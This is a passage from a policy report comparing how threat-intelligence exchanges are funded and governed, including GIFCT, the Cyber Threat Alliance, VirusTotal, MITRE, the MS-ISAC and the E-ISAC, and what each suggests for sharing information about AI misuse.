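GIFCT also uses the member support program to advise existing members, for instance by assessing the threats on their platforms, and its accounts do not separate this spending from the cost of admitting new companies. If the whole amount had been spent on admitting the seven companies that joined in 2025, each would have cost $175,000, so the real figure must be lower. Support also cost more than $1.1 million in 2024, before the new program had its first full year, which suggests that much of it is an ongoing cost of having members rather than a one-time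 cost of admitting them.

Even with that uncertainty, the accounts suggest that software is a small part of a shared detection body's costs. A body that wants small AI developers to take part should expect to spend more on people who help them write policies and connect their systems than on the database.

GIFCT also spends more on research than on hashes. Its academic arm, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology at King's College London, published 120 short analyses in 2025 and flagged 48 accounts or pieces of content to members. Anyone can read the analyses, so members' money pays for a public good as well as a database that only members can use.

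### From donations to dues

Until 2021, GIFCT's only company funders were its founders and board members, according to its *FAQs*. At the end of that year, GIFCT began suggesting donations to all members, scaled to revenue. Companies at the "leadership" level gave more than $750,000 a year. Other members gave less, and their contributions were voluntary.

This left GIFCT dependent on a few large companies. By 2024 its board consisted of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube. If all three gave at the leadership level, they provided at least $2.25 million, or 70% of that year's contributions. Members could use the same database whether or not they donated, so they had little financial reason to give. GIFCT spent $98,231 more than it received in 2024.

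In 2025 GIFCT made dues mandatory to create what it called "a more sustainable and equitable financial model". Contributions rose by 17% and turned the deficit into a surplus of about $522,000. Dues may not explain the whole increase, since the 2025 total also includes money from outside the membership. The annual report gives no fee scale, so a small developer cannot use it to work out what joining would cost. The IWF publishes a range of fees, which is more useful for this.

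GIFCT now requires members to contribute money but not data. Each member decides how far to use the database, and only 23 of the 39 had connected to it or were connecting at the end of 2025. Those 23 mostly host user uploads. The rest pay without using GIFCT's best-known product, presumably because they value the briefings, the emergency alerts and the contact with other companies' investigators.

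Anthropic, which joined in 2025 and also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, is not among the 23. A chatbot developer could use the hashes to check uploaded pictures or training data, but they would be little help with conversations, because only about 200 of the database's 408,000 items are texts.

Companies can avoid the dues by leaving GIFCT. X, formerly Twitter, left in 2025 to focus on its internal safety work, according to GIFCT. It is unclear whether the new dues played any part. Only members can use the database, so X lost access to the shared hashes and the remaining members lost future hashes from a large contributor. Restricting access gives companies a reason to pay, but when a major platform leaves, people can use it to spread videos already in the database.

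### The founders' control of the board

GIFCT's Operating Board provides its operating budget. The founding companies Meta, Microsoft and YouTube hold permanent seats, and the other members elect up to two more companies for one-year terms, according to GIFCT's *Governance*. Discord and Twitch won those seats for 2026. GIFCT (2025) presented their election as a way to reflect a more diverse membership, although Twitch belongs to Amazon and neither is a small company.

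The founders still have three of the five board seats, and they have supplied the chair in each of the past three years. The board also helps confirm new members, and it must decide formally before members can share hashes of an attacker's footage under the emergency procedure. In summer 2024 it rewrote the bylaws to allow the elected seats.

Unlike the IWF, whose trustees are mostly independent, GIFCT gives companies every vote. Outsiders sit on an Independent Advisory Committee, which has a civil society majority and includes government representatives. The committee reports on GIFCT's performance each year but cannot overrule the board. The board also reviews and updates the committee's membership.

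GIFCT planned to open another elected seat in late 2026. If every seat carries one vote, the three elected members could then tie the founders but not outvote them. The elected companies may also hesitate to oppose those that provide most of the money. Compulsory dues could weaken that influence over time if other members pay a larger share.

### A secret list and its critics

*The Rise of Content Cartels*, a 2020 essay by legal scholar Evelyn Douek, is the best-known criticism. Douek uses "content cartels" to mean arrangements in which platforms cooperate to remove material or people without adequate outside oversight, and GIFCT is one of her main examples. Outsiders cannot see what is in its database, so they cannot tell whether it contains mistakes. A wrong decision at one company can spread to many, leaving the speaker with few alternatives. Smaller platforms may also adopt the largest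 platforms' judgements because they lack the staff to make their own. Douek accepted that cooperation could be useful but wanted it to be open to scrutiny.

An error at Meta shows how this can happen. The company wrongly added a cartoon criticising the Colombian police to its internal list of banned images, and its software then removed copies wherever people posted them. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won, yet the cartoon stayed on the list until Meta's Oversight Board took up the case in 2022. With a shared database, the appeals would be spread across several companies, and none would see the whole pattern.

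GIFCT commissioned BSR to assess its effects on human rights and published the assessment in 2021. BSR was concerned about the removal of legitimate speech and about the heavier burden a focus on Islamist groups could place on Muslims. It also recommended widening the board beyond the founders. GIFCT did so more than four years later, when its members elected Discord and Twitch.

GIFCT's main answer to the cartel criticism is that members make their own decisions about every match. This makes the database different from a shared blacklist, but it works only if members have time to review the matches. A small site such as JustPaste.it, which is connected to the database, may be tempted to trust a label from a much larger company.

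Reviewers can use the labels to see why a hash is in the database. The labels also show how much of the database depends on judgement. About 92% of hashes have a behaviour label, and three-quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts, compared with 16% for graphic violence and 2% for imminent, credible threats. Reviewers can usually agree on whether a video shows a killing, but may disagree about whether it glorifies or documents the killing.

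Members can also record whether they agree with a hash's labels and its inclusion in the database. Only about 2% of hashes had such feedback at the end of 2025, and the vast majority of it was positive. This feedback is weak evidence about the other 98%, because members choose which hashes to comment on.

The closest thing to an outside audit came in 2024, when GIFCT and START, an American research consortium on terrorism, produced recommendations for making the database more transparent and accurate. GIFCT planned to carry them out during 2025, according to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*. The review concerned the criteria for inclusion, however, and members may still apply good criteria incorrectly.

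A full audit would be difficult because GIFCT's database contains only hashes. An auditor would have to get the original files from each member company, and members have deleted some of them because their retention periods expired. GIFCT lists this as a reason members may remove a hash, but not as a reason they must. Having an independent body keep the originals, as NCMEC does for child abuse images, would cost far more than running the present database.

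The advisory committee has asked for more influence. In the 2025 report, the committee's chair, Jonathan Russell, wrote that members were "unanimous" in wanting more dynamic and collaborative exchanges with GIFCT and the board. A year later, GIFCT was redesigning the committee to be more flexible and draw more on expertise. The redesign could improve the committee's advice, but it would not meet Douek's objection unless the new committee could inspect the database or require a correction.

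### Sharing more than hashes

In 2025 GIFCT brought together investigators from its member companies, who concluded that hashes were not enough. Extremists move between services, and an investigator who finds a recruiter on a gaming platform may have no file to hash. The group helped shape a new Information Sharing Non-Disclosure Agreement, which is meant to let members exchange other signals under common legal terms, according to GIFCT's *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts* (2026).

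GIFCT expected to adopt the agreement in 2026. It also planned a working group on sharing web addresses, analysing audio and tracing how users move between platforms. Tracing users would bring GIFCT closer to Lantern, the child-safety exchange in which companies warn each other about people as well as files.

Such signals would suit AI developers better than hashes, but they would increase the risk to users, because several companies could act on the same mistaken warning about a person. GIFCT has promised safeguards and consultation with human rights specialists. As in Lantern, members would have to investigate each warning themselves, which would be hardest for companies with few investigators.

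## Members who must contribute data: the Cyber Threat Alliance, VirusTotal and MITRE

GIFCT charges its members but lets each decide how much data to contribute, while the Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA) requires both money and data. Under the CTA's give-to-get rule, a security company that sends no data loses access to everyone else's. VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that scans suspicious files, adopted a similar rule in 2016. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has a looser rule for reports of AI incidents.

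### The Cyber Threat Alliance's points system

Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec informally agreed to share threat information in 2014. In 2017 they made the Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA) an independent organisation, with Cisco and Check Point also as founders. All six sold security products, so each was giving rivals information that it could have used to win customers. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* (2017) explains that contributions are compulsory because, in many exchanges, large companies supply most of the intelligence and smaller members take more than they give, which can cause resentment.

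Cyber Threat Alliance members send in "observables", such as internet addresses and malicious files, along with context, such as the suspected group and the industry it is attacking. In 2017, according to Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it’s good to share* (2017), members had to earn at least 10,000 points a day from an algorithm that awarded five points for each observable new to the database and ten for each piece of context. A company could reach the minimum with 2,000 new observables and no context, or with 286 that each came with three pieces of context. In return, it got a full copy of the database, which updated every five minutes by default.

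The CTA later moved to a weekly minimum. Its chief executive, Michael Daniel, formerly President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, told SC Media that the bylaws required members to submit a certain amount of data each week, which the CTA grades. It can expel a company that falls short, but Daniel said it had never had to, and that it had never rejected an applicant for failing to meet its criteria. The threat of expulsion may be working, or the minimum may be low enough for any established security company to meet. Companies that could not meet it may also never have applied.

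The volume of sharing suggests that the minimum is low for most members. Members shared about 11 million observables a month, with an average of three pieces of context per observable, according to Palo Alto Networks' *We Can't Do It Alone* (2023). Divided among the CTA's 32 members in 2024, that is more than 11,000 a day per member, about forty times what the 2017 rule required. Large companies probably share far more than the average, so the rule may matter mainly to the smallest contributors.

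### Members pay dues as well

The CTA's members paid $2.73 million in dues in 2024, 89% of its revenue, according to the tax filing republished by Siviq. That averages about $85,000 per member, but fees rise with a company's global revenue. A forum post, *How threat intelligence is shared between vendors*, quotes the CTA's description of three tiers. Charter members commit the most money and staff and get a guaranteed board seat. Affiliate members can stand for election to the board. Contributing members pay a reduced fee and cannot sit on the board, but can join the committee on algorithms and intelligence. No tier lets a company pay extra instead of sharing data.

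The CTA's income has not grown with its membership. It received $3.08 million in 2017, when it had about a dozen members, and $3.07 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Cyber Threat Alliance Inc*. Revenue per member fell from roughly $257,000 to $96,000, presumably because many of the newer members are smaller companies on lower fees. The CTA spent more than it received in 2018, 2022 and 2024. Its net assets at the end of 2024 would have covered about ten weeks of spending, whereas the IWF aims to keep a year of essential costs in reserve. The give-to-get rule keeps data coming in, but the CTA still has to raise money for its staff, who account for 58% of its costs.

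### VirusTotal cuts off companies that only take

VirusTotal began in 2004. Anyone could upload a suspicious file and see results from many antivirus scanners, and the companies that supplied the scanners received new malware to study in return. Security companies could also collect the results automatically through an API.

By 2016 a growing number of security start-ups were using this data without giving anything back, according to The Register (2016). Infosecurity Magazine reported a claim by Raimund Genes, chief technology officer of the antivirus company Trend Micro, that some smaller firms used VirusTotal's results in place of "pattern files", the lists of known malware that a scanner checks against. Trend Micro competed with those firms. Individual cases were hard to establish. Eckelberry's blog (2016) quoted a SentinelOne document that described checking files against VirusTotal,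 then added SentinelOne's reply that the document was old and had named VirusTotal by mistake.

VirusTotal announced in May 2016 that any company wanting antivirus results through its programming interface had to add its own scanner to the public website. New scanners also needed certification or independent reviews that followed the best practices of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body. VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) also reminded vendors not to copy one another's detections without checking them.

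Most established antivirus companies had supplied scanners from the start, so the change required little of them. Genes endorsed it on Trend Micro's behalf in *All in for security*. Palo Alto Networks had helped to found the CTA, which requires its members to share data, yet according to Eckelberry's blog, which drew on a Reuters report, it had used VirusTotal without participating in the community. Palo Alto Networks (2016) responded within days that the change had no impact on its customers.

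According to SecurityWeek's *Endpoint Security Wars*, the rule looked at first like a move by older companies to shut out newer vendors, many of which detected malware with machine learning rather than pattern files. At least four of the newer companies then joined AMTSO. One of them, Endgame, passed an independent test and added its machine-learning engine to VirusTotal, so the rule gave the service at least some detection technology it would otherwise have lacked.

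WinAntiRansom, a small vendor's program that blocked ransomware, also did not fit the rule because it had no conventional scanner to contribute. According to a user's post in the forum thread *So I guess WinAntiRansom has indeed abandoned their VT integration?*, its developer complained that VirusTotal had cut it off without notice and that a company could not pay to regain access. A forum post is weak evidence, but the problem is plausible, since a company may have many customers and nothing to contribute in the required format.

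### Does sharing replace a firm's own security spending?

A vendor that used VirusTotal instead of doing its own research was letting other companies' spending replace its own. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn modelled this effect in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). A firm spends on security until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected losses. When a second firm shares what it has learned, some of the second firm's spending also protects the first, so the first can spend less.

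Suppose two firms each want 10 units of protection, and half of what either firm spends also protects the other if it shares its findings. (The numbers are invented, and the example is simpler than the published model.)

| | Firm A spends | Firm B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 10 | 10 |
| Both share | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Only B shares | 5 | 10 |

When both share, each spends 6.7 and gets another 3.3 units of protection from the other, so both save a third and are as safe as before. But if A keeps its findings to itself while B still shares, B has to spend the full 10, half of which helps A, so A needs to spend only 5. B then has no reason to keep sharing, and once it stops, both go back to spending 10.

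In the full model, sharing always reduces spending but may raise or lower security. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms will break a sharing agreement unless something gives them a reason to keep it. A give-to-get rule gives them a reason because A loses B's findings when it withholds its own, which rules out the bottom row of the table. A minimum contribution also limits how far a member can cut its own research, since it needs something to submit.

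Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a different result by adding competition for customers. In their model, a more secure product attracts buyers and eases the pressure to cut prices. Sharing and investment then become "strategic complements", meaning each makes the other more worthwhile, so firms that share also spend more on their own security. The gains are larger for bigger firms and for firms whose products are close substitutes.

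Which result applies depends largely on whether customers will pay for better security. The CTA's members sell security, so they are closer to Gal-Or and Ghose's firms. Daniel has argued that they still compete as hard after sharing, but over who analyses data best instead of who holds the most. AI developers are probably closer to the firms in the earlier model. Someone who falls for a scam written with a chatbot is usually not the chatbot's customer, so a developer wins few sales by preventing the scam and may use other companies' findings to spend less on security itself. Pressure from regulators or the threat of lawsuits could change that. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures what companies did after joining an exchange.

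### MITRE's AI incident reports

MITRE launched its AI Incident Sharing initiative in 2024 to collect reports of attacks on AI systems in use and accidents involving them. Anyone can submit an incident through a website, and MITRE removes identifying details before passing it on. Submitting an incident also makes an organisation eligible to receive the protected reports, but MITRE decides whom to admit and, unlike the CTA, has no points total that guarantees access.

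Contributing a single incident is much easier than meeting a daily or weekly quota, and a small developer could do it. But a company that has had no incidents, or has failed to notice them, has nothing to offer. A company that has had a serious incident may fear that sharing it will harm its reputation, though anonymity should help. The initiative also excludes much of what misuse teams look for. It covers attacks on AI systems, such as tricking a company's AI agent into revealing data, but not crimes that merely use AI, such as writing fraudulent emails with a chatbot.

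Companies fund the work through the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the MITRE research centre behind the initiative. The centre says its members propose and choose projects and share the cost. Those in the top tier, called Research Partners, contribute the most and help set the centre's direction. According to its *2025 Impact Report* (2025), the centre had more than 50 members and data contributors and had released 52 projects in six years. An organisation can therefore contribute an incident without paying for the centre, which makes it easier to take part, but the exchange depends on sponsors who may later prefer other projects.

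### Volume, quality and false reports

A quota encourages members to send whatever counts towards it. Under the CTA's 2017 scoring, a list of 2,000 throwaway web addresses earned as many points as 286 well-documented clues, although attackers can replace such addresses in minutes. The CTA reduced this problem by giving context twice as many points as novelty, and Daniel said the algorithm would change as members learned which information was most useful. According to its launch announcement in The Hans India (2017), the CTA also planned to give members more access based on both the value and the volume of their data.

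Members earn no points for some valuable information. During the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in May 2017, security companies assumed that the infection was arriving by email and that they had not found the messages. When the CTA's members compared notes, they discovered that none of them had seen one, which suggested another route. WannaCry spread through a flaw in Windows networking. Daniel estimated that comparing notes cut 24 to 72 hours from the response. No company could have submitted the finding to a database, because it depended on knowing that none of the others had found an email either.

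AMTSO's exchange puts more weight on checking what members contribute. It encourages members to contribute at least 200 malicious samples a day for full access to its feed, and it contacts those who send samples of little value. AMTSO reports that about 90% of the samples it verifies are malicious. VirusTotal sets no quota and relies on independent testing before it admits a scanner.

Testing a scanner before it joins VirusTotal does not stop its maker from copying other companies' results later. In 2010 the antivirus company Kaspersky labelled ten harmless files as malicious and uploaded them to VirusTotal. Within ten days, as many as 14 other companies were flagging them too. Agreement among many scanners can therefore reflect one company's mistake, much as several platforms might repeat one member's error in GIFCT's database.

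These safeguards would be harder to apply to AI misuse. An analyst can run a suspicious file on an isolated computer and watch what it does, but no equivalent test can show whether a customer who asked about network intrusion is a criminal. The CTA's data mostly describes malware and the computers that attackers use, whereas an AI developer's reports would often concern its own customers. A daily quota of such reports would give developers a reason to treat more customers as suspects, and other companies might then ban those customers. The Frontier Model Forum avoids that incentive because its members share voluntarily, but it may receive less data as a result.

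### What can a small developer give?

The CTA scales its fees to revenue, but in 2017 it described a single 10,000-point minimum for members in general. A security company with thousands of customers can reach that figure easily by automating its submissions. An AI start-up that catches a few abusive accounts a month could not come close, even with unusually good reports. Specialists pose a similar problem. Daniel said the CTA was still learning how to handle members such as Dragos, which focuses on industrial control systems.

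In *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge*, Daniel (2025) suggests that companies share what they can produce better than their peers. The CTA exchanges ten types of intelligence, from technical clues to advice on best practices, and Daniel thinks most companies need only a few of them. An AI exchange could apply this principle by giving members credit for work that does not require many customers, such as testing a shared classifier in a less common language or checking other members' reports for mistakes. GIFCT's members had given feedback on only about 2% of its hashes, so a small developer that reviewed entries carefully might contribute more than one that submitted more hashes.

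## When a government stops paying: the MS-ISAC and the planned AI-ISAC

The Cyber Threat Alliance requires its members to pay and contribute data. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns US state and local governments of cyberattacks, was free to members for about two decades because the federal government funded it. That funding ended on 30 September 2025, and by June 2026 the centre had lost about 70% of its members. The Trump administration has proposed a similar centre for AI.

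### What members got for free

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit based in upstate New York, runs the MS-ISAC. The MS-ISAC began in the early 2000s and first received federal money in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). Its members include state agencies, cities, school districts, libraries, hospitals and police departments.

Much of the MS-ISAC's intelligence comes from members' own systems. Its Albert sensors check network traffic for signs of intrusion, a domain-blocking service stops computers from connecting to harmful websites, and other software monitors individual machines. CIS analysts watch around the clock. When they help one member with an attack that looks new and likely to spread, they alert the others, CIS executive Carlos Kizzee told county officials in October 2026 (National Association of Counties, *Cybersecurity group retools after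 funding cut*, 2026).

CIS staff also helped members recover from attacks, which matters to a town whose one IT employee may have no time to act on a list of suspicious addresses. According to Government Technology, 78% of the counties that responded to a National Association of Counties survey used MS-ISAC services.

The MS-ISAC's operating budget was $27 million in fiscal 2025, according to Smart Cities Dive. Divided among its 18,574 members, that is about $1,450 each.

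### A cut in two steps

On 6 March 2025 the federal government cancelled funding for ten categories of work, including threat analysis, incident response and help for new members, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*. Reports of the amount range from $8.3 million (Smart Cities Dive) to $10 million (National Association of Counties). The government kept paying for Albert sensors, domain blocking and security advisories until its agreement with CIS expired on 30 September.

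CIS spent about $1 million a month of its own money to keep the cancelled services running, according to StateScoop. Its sales of security products may have made this easier. An exchange without a parent organisation could have closed within weeks. The Cyber Threat Alliance, for example, has net assets equal to about ten weeks of its spending.

CISA, the federal agency that had funded the MS-ISAC, called the funding's expiry in September a "planned end" and said it would support state and local governments directly. CISA offers them grants, free vulnerability scans, regional advisers and help coordinating their response to attacks. Its list of services does not include round-the-clock monitoring. The Trump administration was also shrinking CISA, which left many state and local officials unsure how far they could rely on it, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era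 after losing federal funding*.

### The new fees

CIS introduced fees in June 2025. An organisation can join on its own, at a price that depends on its annual operating budget. A state can instead pay a fee based on its population to cover every eligible public body within its borders. The Center for Internet Security's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services* gives these prices:

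| Type of membership | Annual fee |
|---|---|
| One organisation, budget under $25 million | up to $1,495 |
| One organisation, budget over $1 billion | $29,995 |
| Whole state, under 1 million people | $175,000 |
| Whole state, 15 to 25 million people | $850,000 |

The fees rise more slowly than members' size. An organisation in the top tier has at least forty times the budget of one in the lowest tier but pays only twenty times as much. A state with 900,000 people would pay about 19 cents per resident, compared with about 4 cents in a state of 20 million.

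Organisations in the lowest tier that cannot afford the fee can apply for a free first year. In June 2026, 254 of the 1,592 members in that tier had free or discounted memberships, according to Cybersecurity Dive. At full price, the other 1,338 would bring in about $2 million a year, or 7% of the 2025 budget. CIS therefore loses little by waiving fees for the smallest members, but it needs states and larger organisations to pay.

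CIS also releases some information free to the public after a delay. Its advisories typically appear within 72 hours of reaching members, and its analysts' reports about two weeks after. GTG-50020, the criminal who attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, would have finished long before a free analysts' report came out.

In February 2026 Kizzee described MS-ISAC Connect, a more generous free tier that would let any eligible organisation meet its peers, attend events and use the data the centre produces. CIS was still working out the details. If that data included current alerts, organisations that mainly wanted information would have less reason to pay.

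### Who left

| | 30 September 2025 | Mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States and territories | 56 | 23 |
| Local organisations | about 18,500 | about 5,600 |
| **Total** | **18,574** | **5,618** |

About 2,700 of the remaining local organisations had their own memberships, and another 2,895 belonged through statewide memberships paid for by fifteen states. By November 2026, sixteen states had statewide memberships. CIS's chief executive, John Gilligan, called keeping almost half the states a "huge success" and said the total was not far from what CIS had projected.

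Washington State left the MS-ISAC because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost access as a result. After reviewing its own security programmes, Kentucky decided that membership was not worth the money. Colorado and Michigan also left. Connecticut found the money but did not know whether it could keep paying.

Many states had already passed their budgets when CIS announced the fees. States also could not pay them with federal cybersecurity grants, according to StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026), even though CISA had presented those grants as part of its replacement support. In June 2026 the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which helps administer the grants, ruled that states could use them to buy individual CIS services. It still excluded memberships that bundled several services, because it could not tell whether their price was reasonable,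 according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Grant Funding*. CIS has since announced that the grants can also pay for membership.

Some organisations have not joined even though their state has paid. CIS says that statewide memberships cover close to 28,000 eligible organisations, but only about a tenth of that number had enrolled through their states by June 2026. NCMEC's free hash list also has low take-up. Under the MS-ISAC (2026) membership agreement, a local body that enrols through its state can lose its membership if the state does not pay.

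CIS had set a deadline of 30 September 2025, but by February 2026 it had not removed any of the organisations that did not pay. "We cannot just let them go," Kizzee said. CIS began removing them in spring 2026, starting with those that made little use of its services. A club needs to exclude non-payers to collect dues, but excluding a small town may leave its hospital or water supply easier to attack.

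The centre has lost a much smaller share of its data than of its members. In June 2026 it was still collecting data from roughly 400,000 devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, both slightly fewer than before. Gilligan said that the quality of its intelligence had not fallen. Gilligan has an interest in selling memberships, but the claim is plausible if most of the organisations that left had no sensors. Their departure would then have ended their own service without much reducing the information available to the remaining members.

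The first big round of renewals under the new model has not happened yet. Organisations that joined before September 2025 got 18 months for the price of 12, so their first memberships expire between December 2026 and February 2027. CIS has reduced the MS-ISAC's staff and replaced its welcome sessions with a self-guided tour, which may make it harder for small organisations to get started.

### OpenAI's pilot with the MS-ISAC

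In September 2026 CIS and OpenAI announced a pilot to help state and local governments defend themselves with AI. According to the Center for Internet Security (2026), participants will use OpenAI's technology to find security weaknesses, check which ones are real and decide which to fix first. CIS will draw on the MS-ISAC's experience and publish what the participants learn. OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, said the work was meant to bring tools, training and support to smaller teams.

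This is an in-kind contribution, like Microsoft's donation of PhotoDNA, and it may also win OpenAI customers. The announcement gives no dollar value and does not state whether participants will pay anything. The pilot does not replace the federal money that paid for analysts and alerts. It also does not commit OpenAI to sharing what its investigators know about attackers who use ChatGPT, which few others could supply.

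### The planned AI-ISAC

The Trump administration called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, between the two cuts to the MS-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, with help from the White House's cyber director and the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, according to MeriTalk. It would be the first ISAC dedicated to a technology instead of an industry.

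The plan had no membership list. The AI-ISAC's stated purpose is to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, so its users would probably include hospitals, banks and power companies as well as AI developers. Cybersecurity Dive expected it to help AI companies exchange information and to brief the government on threats such as sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and flaws in AI models. All of these concern cybersecurity, so the AI-ISAC might leave out biological threats, as CISA's playbook does.

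In February 2026 the AI-ISAC existed only as a draft memo. Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said officials were considering several options and had no launch date. He wanted to avoid duplicating what private companies already had, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The Frontier Model Forum's members had agreed to share information nearly a year earlier. It is unclear how far the memo has progressed since February.

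The Action Plan provided no money for the AI-ISAC, and Andersen announced none. Other ISACs generally rely on members' dues, according to the Washington Examiner's *Washington limits states’ access to critical cyber resources*, although a compulsory levy pays for the electricity industry's centre. The government could therefore found the AI-ISAC and still leave it to charge its members. Small developers might then have to choose between paying and going without, as the towns that left the MS-ISAC did.

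The federal government already has a channel for AI threat information, which CISA set out in its voluntary playbook of January 2025. Companies report through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the agency's partnership with industry. The government pays the staff who handle the reports, so a small developer can take part cheaply. But CISA has shrunk, and the process can only work as quickly as the agency can handle the reports.

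### A French network looks for funding

The Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit that brings governments and other organisations together on security issues, launched the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC) in mid-2026. Its partners include Microsoft and the Cyber Threat Alliance, according to CyberScoop's *French nonprofit starts global intelligence and research hub for AI cyber threats*. It hopes to build an international coalition of governments and businesses that can respond quickly to AI-related threats.

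INTAiC plans to maintain a regularly updated account of how attackers use AI. It will cover attackers' abilities and methods more than individual incidents, so it will help governments and companies set priorities but be less useful for blocking a particular attacker. The account does not need to contain customers' details, so INTAiC can share it much more widely than an exchange can share its alerts.

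The network also wants to develop independent experts who can assess what frontier models can do in cyberattacks. Governments, research institutions and non-profits will look for ways to fund this work. Much of the expertise is now inside AI companies, which has raised concerns that US agencies rely too heavily on them to explain the risks. If AI developers paid for the independent assessments directly, the assessors might face a similar conflict of interest. INTAiC's backers say funding is needed but have not yet identified a lasting source.

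### The legal protection for sharing

A company that shares threat information risks a lawsuit from a customer whose details it reveals, or an investigation into its dealings with competitors. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces both risks in the United States. It gives companies an antitrust exemption and protects them from liability when they share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures under its rules. Companies must first remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. The Act also exempts what they send to the government from freedom-of-information requests and limits regulators' use of it.

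Under the Act, a developer could share the address of a server controlling malware, but would need another legal basis to share a list of users who had asked suspicious questions about chemistry.

Congress wrote the Act's main provisions to last ten years, and they expired on 30 September 2025, the same day as the MS-ISAC's funding. A temporary spending law revived them on 12 November until 30 January 2026, and in February another spending law extended them to 30 September 2026. Anyone relying on the Act now needs to check whether Congress has renewed it again. Such short extensions make it hard for lawyers to approve an exchange meant to last for years.

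Companies have also lost a protected setting for discussing threats with officials. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) provided one from 2006 until the Department of Homeland Security closed it in 2025. Its replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), began in mid-2026 without CIPAC's liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, chief security officer at Health-ISAC, which serves the health sector, said industry leaders had relied on those protections to speak candidly.

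The 2015 Act does not fully replace that protection, because executives may also want to discuss why their defences failed or which supplier they suspect. ANCHOR-CI will include councils for industries that span several sectors (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*), and AI seems to fit that description. But AI developers would have to talk to the government and one another without the legal protection that other industries used to have, and the framework's initial authorisation lasts only two years.

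### Is public money worth the risk?

Public funding brought in thousands of organisations that later proved unable or unwilling to pay. Many were small, but the whole network gained when one of them reported a new attack. Unlike local governments, small AI developers can in principle raise their prices to cover a new fee, but they may lose customers to rivals that spend nothing on detection.

A public funder can also be more neutral than an industry founder. Three of GIFCT's four founders provide much of its money and hold most of the seats on its board. The Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Charter* allows only one voting member for each state, territory, county or tribe, so a large state cannot get extra votes by paying more. But neutrality among members does not make a government neutral towards AI companies. A developer may hesitate to describe its own failures to officials who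 could tell a regulator.

The greater weakness is dependence on a single budget. The federal government cancelled part of the MS-ISAC's funding midyear and let the rest expire less than seven months later. States and towns had no time to plan for the fees. NCMEC, which also depends mostly on government money, would be vulnerable to similar sudden cuts.

The *Guaranteeing Universal Access to Cybersecurity Act*, which U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced in June 2026, would provide $50 million a year for the MS-ISAC from fiscal 2027, nearly twice the centre's 2025 budget. The centre would not have to win the money again each year, although a later Congress could repeal the law. The Senate sent the bill to committee, and it will expire with the current Congress in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it.

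A narrower subsidy that covered only small members' fees would cost less. About 13,000 organisations left the MS-ISAC. Paying their fees would cost about $19 million a year if all of them qualified for the lowest tier, and more in practice because some are larger. An AI exchange would probably have far fewer small members to subsidise. If larger developers covered the fixed costs, a future budget cut could force out the small developers but would be less likely to threaten the exchange itself.

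## Compulsory levies: the electricity sector's E-ISAC, FINRA and a proposed AI standards body

When the MS-ISAC began charging fees, about 70% of its members left. US electricity suppliers, by contrast, are required by federal law to help pay for their own threat exchange, the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), whether they use it or not. Brokers must similarly pay the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates them. In September 2026, news outlets reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an AI standards body on FINRA's model, but without a law to make its fees compulsory.

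In the earlier example, ten developers all gained from a shared detector, but none had a reason to pay for it alone. A levy that legally requires them to split the cost removes any gain from refusing. But a small developer for which the detector is worth less than its share of the cost now loses money, whereas it could have stayed out of a voluntary club. Firms also cannot leave to show that the price is too high, so somebody else has to decide how much to spend.

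### How utilities pay for the E-ISAC

The E-ISAC collects reports of cyber and physical attacks on the grid and warns the rest of the industry. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that writes and enforces reliability standards, runs it.

NERC's authority to charge stems from the blackout of August 2003, which left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity. In 2005 Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section allows the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify a single organisation to set reliability standards, and requires that organisation to share its costs fairly among electricity users. FERC chose NERC in 2006.

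NERC sends FERC a budget every year. Its filing for 2025, NERC (2024), divides the charge, called an assessment, first by country, then among regions and finally among "load-serving entities", the companies that supply customers with electricity. The division is based mainly on net energy for load, which is the electricity an area uses plus what it loses on the wires. The companies pass the cost on in their customers' bills.

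For 2026, NERC's board approved a 4.3% larger budget and a 4.9% larger assessment, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. NERC consulted the E-ISAC's Member Executive Committee beforehand. FERC accepted the budget on 30 October 2025, along with those of six regional bodies, including WECC, which oversees the western grid.

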